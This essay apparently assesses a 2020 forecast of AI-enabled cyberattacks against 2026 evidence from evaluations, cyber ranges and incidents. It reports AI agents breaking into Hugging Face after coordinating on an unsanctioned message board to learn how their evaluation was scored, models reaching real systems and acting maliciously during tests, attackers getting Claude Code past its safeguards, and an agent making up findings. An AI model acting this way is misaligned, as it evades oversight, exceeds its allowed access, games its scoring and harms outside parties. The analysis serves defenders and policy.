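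In such cases, people only set the goal and built the test, and a model did the work that the report expected would still need people. But GPT-6 Astra failed at most of the medium and hard challenges, and at every one in the top category, "Elite". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. For now, human experts have a significant role against the best-defended systems, and elsewhere people still have to verify and fix what the models find. That is a much weaker claim than "always", and after the jump from 34 to 86 between two models, there is little reason to expect the remaining gap to last.

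### Evading defences

Buchanan and colleagues had more evidence for their prediction about evasion than for some of their others. In 2016 researchers used a genetic algorithm to repeatedly alter malicious code until antivirus software no longer recognised it. Other researchers fooled classifiers with changes invisible to people. Some analysts also suspected that Emotet, a large network of hijacked computers, used machine learning to recognise honeypots, decoy machines that defenders set up to study attackers. Buchanan and colleagues concluded that such methods would make evasion "significantly easier".

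Irregular's results are disappointing by that standard. In Irregular's shorter, self-contained tasks, the success rate at evasion was 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while it rose from 94 to 100 percent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent in vulnerability research and exploitation. GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22 tasks, and both must have been about evasion because it never failed in the other two areas.

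The three areas had only 22 tasks between them, so the evasion score must rest on only a few, and Irregular does not explain why it stayed flat. Part of the reason may be that evasion gives less feedback. An agent that tries an exploit usually learns at once whether it worked, but an intruder who sets off a silent alarm may learn nothing until the defenders respond. The 2016 algorithm could test each new version against the antivirus software and try again, which real intruders often can't do.

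Email filters are much easier to get past. In the German experiment, the researchers had set the university's filter to let their messages through, but they found that it would otherwise have flagged 1 of 3,949. The models needed no special skill at evasion, because a well-written phishing email looks like any other email. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could still have caught the campaign by its repeated sender names once somebody had noticed the pattern.

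### Who benefits from dual-use tools

The fifth premise is that these tools help whichever side has the resources and skill to use them well. Buchanan and colleagues called the question of whether machine learning favours attackers or defenders "almost certainly far too broad to be useful". The answer does seem to differ between phishing and software flaws.

Defenders have good tools against phishing too. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It caught 97 percent of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones, though 18 is far too few to show how often such a filter would block real mail. The contrast with the university's filter suggests that much depends on what an organisation has installed, which is consistent with the report. Heiding and colleagues still judged that language models increase attackers' incentives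 far more than they benefit defenders.

CNAS argued in 2025 that costs may favour attackers. They clearly do in phishing, because an email costs three cents, one click among thousands can be enough, and software updates don't stop people from clicking.

Defenders have a better chance with software flaws, because the maker of a program can search its own code before attackers do, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it. Project Glasswing was an attempt to use this advantage by giving defenders the stronger model first. One participant, Palo Alto Networks, said models of this kind did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. The project supports the report's view that organisation matters more than technology, although an AI company decided which defenders would benefit first.

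The weak point is the time between the release of a fix and its installation. Jacobs and colleagues cite data from almost 300 companies showing that half of all vulnerabilities stayed open for more than 100 days and a quarter for more than 392. Once a flaw is public, an attacker needs only an exploit, and exploit development is where Mythos Preview made its clearest advance. Finding more flaws, as defenders did in the spring of 2026, therefore helps only those who install the fixes in time. Epoch AI expects that companies would have to patch much faster if such models became widely available. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend suggests that other models would catch up in about that time. At the patching pace in the older company data, more than a quarter of the flaws would still be open by then.

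## Reinforcement learning and attacks that run without a human operator

A phishing email or an exploit usually gets an attacker into one machine. The attacker then has to work out what that machine can reach, which other machines matter and how to get to them unnoticed. In 2020 this required a human operator. The fourth premise is that reinforcement learning might eventually automate it.

### Lessons from Go and StarCraft

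Buchanan and colleagues based this premise mainly on games. A program that learns chess by imitating grandmasters mostly plays the sort of moves they play. DeepMind's AlphaZero instead learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it found new strategies in all three. Another DeepMind program, AlphaStar, reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II, a video game whose players act in real time with incomplete information, much as an intruder in an unfamiliar network does.

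"Automating Cyber Attacks" also emphasizes how quickly reinforcement learning had progressed. Some experts had expected a computer to need another decade to beat the best Go players, but it took less than two years. Observers expected StarCraft II to take five years. The report puts the actual time at eighteen months, although the two sources it cites are more than two years apart. Because of these misjudgements, it does not rule out a usable system for attackers "within the next few years".

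Games suit reinforcement learning unusually well because a program can easily play millions of matches under the real rules and always learns who won. Buchanan and colleagues concede in a note that AlphaZero was built for games in which both players see everything, and that many leading systems did not generalise well beyond narrow uses.

### Learning to attack a small network

The CSET report cites *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, in which Schwartz (2019) built a simulator and trained agents to attack the networks in it. The simulator models an attack as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. The state is what the agent knows about each machine, and an action is a scan or an exploit aimed at one machine. The agent earns 10 points for capturing a sensitive machine and loses 1 point for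 every action.

Nobody tells the agent how likely an exploit is to work. It keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how many points it can expect from taking action *a* in state *s*, and corrects the estimate after each attempt:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent just received, *s′* is the new state, and the maximum is the value of the best action available there. The step size α, 0.1 in the simplest version, sets how far one result moves the estimate. The discount γ, 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. Over many attempts, the value of a sensitive machine raises the estimates for the earlier moves that made it reachable, so the agent learns to pivot.

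Schwartz's main test networks each had 16 machines, two of them sensitive, and an attacker had to capture at least three machines to finish. After two minutes of training on a laptop, the best of three learning methods succeeded in all 30 test runs on each network. On the standard network, an agent that chose actions at random succeeded in 12 of 30 runs. Its best run took 118 actions, compared with four for the trained agents.

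Two of the three methods deteriorated quickly on networks of more than 18 machines, and the third, which held up to 33, did worse than random at 43. The number of situations an agent may have to evaluate grows very fast as machines are added. If each machine is either captured or not, 16 machines allow 65,536 combinations and 43 allow almost nine trillion. The agents had trained for only two minutes on a laptop, and Schwartz expected more time to help. Buchanan and colleagues also saw little reason to think the computing demands would prove insurmountable. One proposal was to have one system choose the next machine and another choose the exploit.

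A harder problem to overcome was that Schwartz tested each agent on the network it had trained on and gave it a map of the connections. Attackers rarely have a copy of the victim's network to practise on. Buchanan and colleagues saw this as another case of the training-data obstacle, since an accurate simulation might need data from inside the target. They hoped that simulating the key features, such as vulnerable machines and the trust relationships between them, might be enough.

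Researchers had not solved this by 2024. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024), which extends Schwartz's simulator, criticises existing work for ignoring whether agents could cope with networks they had not trained on. Agents that could not do so were of no use in real environments.

### Language first, rewards second

The agents that now move through networks by themselves are language models, which developers train in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing and program code. Doing this well requires learning a good deal about what the text describes, including operating systems, error messages and old vulnerabilities. In the second, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks with results that a computer or another model can score,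 such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and the training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to success.

Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software tools. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to write the next command, in a cycle that can continue for hours.

Such an agent doesn't need a copy of the victim's network, because it already has general knowledge of how networks work and finds out the rest during the attack. Interaction with the target matters a great deal. When the security firm XBOW tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model did worse without access to the running system than without the source code, even where the flaw was purely in the code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

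OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" in an upcoming model called Astra. This fits the explanation from CSET's Jessica Ji that models got better at hacking because they got better at coding. But OpenAI did not explain which part of the training was responsible, so the contribution of reinforcement learning remains uncertain.

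The forecast was right that software would be able to plan its way through an unfamiliar network, though this took five to six years, which is longer than "a few" usually means. Buchanan and colleagues were about half right on the mechanism. They expected a specialised system that would practise on simulated networks, and they discussed text generators under phishing, but the systems that learned to pivot between machines were text generators. They also noted, citing AlphaStar, that reinforcement learning works especially well on a foundation of supervised learning. Developers train today's agents in a way much closer to that than to AlphaZero's self-play.

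### AISI's three ranges

Testers can now also buy realistic simulated networks. The security company SpecterOps advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios for evaluating AI systems on its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*. It also helped the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, build the ranges used to produce the best public record of what agents can do inside a network.

The first, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

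The second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it at first, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A later version of the same model completed the attack. When Buchanan and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might suit industrial sabotage, they had in mind a system trained on a good model of the equipment, whereas Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. The makers of CRASHOVERRIDE had written knowledge of the equipment into their program by hand.

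AISI published results for the third and hardest range, "Zero Energy", on 1 December 2026.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
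| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could be chance, since there were only ten runs each. The results on Zero Energy are unlikely to be chance. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78 percent, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than one time in twenty.

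Zero Energy also differs from the earlier ranges, in which the designers had planted a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route, so the models had to find ways through that its builders had not intended. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the range. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

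Some of the progress comes from letting models work for longer. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used during an attack improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. Newer models also get further with the same computing power. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling in a year. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace.

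### The "Critical" threshold

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model's abilities call for stronger precautions. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and write working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

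On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused the internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model when it later released it. According to Constantin, AISI thought the Zero Energy results supported that rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

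Much depends on what counts as hardened. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design, but the range was a simulation. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and devices, it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The range provides good evidence for the second route to the threshold but little about the first.

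### Nobody watching

All three ranges lack a security team that fights back. The Last Ones did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. In April, AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Zero Energy, though better protected, had no security team watching. A median run would give an alert defender 15.4 hours to notice and react.

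This matters because stealth seems to be a weak point. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of test networks released in June, found that agents triggered honeypots and left warning signs under defensive pressure. Their performance also varied between runs, and they often failed to complete the later stages of an attack. The finding about inconsistency is now out of date, at least on one network, where GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect record. The honeypot finding still stands and is consistent with Irregular's flat scores for evasion.

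Thesis9 also notes that an error in setting up Zero Energy gave the model a head start. Without the error, the model might have needed more time or failed in some runs.

AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. This is the right way to measure capability, but an ordinary customer would first have to get past refusals and monitoring. The range results show what an attacker could do with an equally capable model that had no restrictions.

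Agents can also find such routes in real systems. In a defensive exercise, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a real cloud setup. One found, for less than £150, a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### Espionage with human supervisors

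The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 came before any of these range results. Anthropic's Claude Code agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS. The attackers had built software around Claude Code, mostly from commercial and open-source components, that let it use hacking tools, carry out long attacks and get past its safeguards.

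People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agent found and approved further actions. The 10 to 20 percent of the work they did included the most important decisions. They were also needed to catch mistakes, because Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made them up. An attacker who tries to use a made-up password wastes time and may attract attention.

IAPS describes the targets as well defended, which seems inconsistent with its observation that the agent exploited gaps such as unpatched systems and default passwords. The impact of the operation is unknown. The campaign suggests that agents could already do most of the work in an intrusion but still needed human supervision. In the Cairn attacks the following autumn, the agents needed only very brief instructions.

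### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. According to OpenAI, the attack did not involve Astra, the model that later solved Zero Energy.

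Buchanan and colleagues wrote that networks of hijacked computers might one day coordinate in a similar way, sharing what they learned and dividing up tasks without explicit instructions, probably with the help of reinforcement learning. They said there was no evidence of this yet. They imagined that an attacker would be in charge, whereas the agents at Hugging Face seem to have worked together towards an aim of their own.

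That aim is a known hazard of reinforcement learning. Buchanan and colleagues wrote that a learning system needs a single measurable objective, which attackers often lack. But a system trained to score well may also learn to target the scoring itself, which is a plausible explanation of what METR found. For an attacker, such an agent has some of the drawbacks of the Morris Worm, whose author could not stop it once it was released.

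The break-in was the most dramatic of several such incidents, which are better evidence of the models' autonomy than of their skill. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. Agents that AISI had deliberately given internet access also carried out malicious activity on GitHub, a platform for software developers.

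### The NCSC's assessment

In early November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that software makers were fixing flaws at a remarkable rate, with more than a thousand fixes to the Linux kernel alone in one month, but that experts had not seen a corresponding increase in exploitation. Horne attributed the danger to old, tolerated vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and use at scale, rather than to new methods of attack. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

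NCSC's language became stronger after Zero Energy. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's results, warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. Keeping attackers out makes particular sense if agents can find their own way around a network once inside. Installing fixes within hours will be difficult for organisations that take months, as many did in the older company data.
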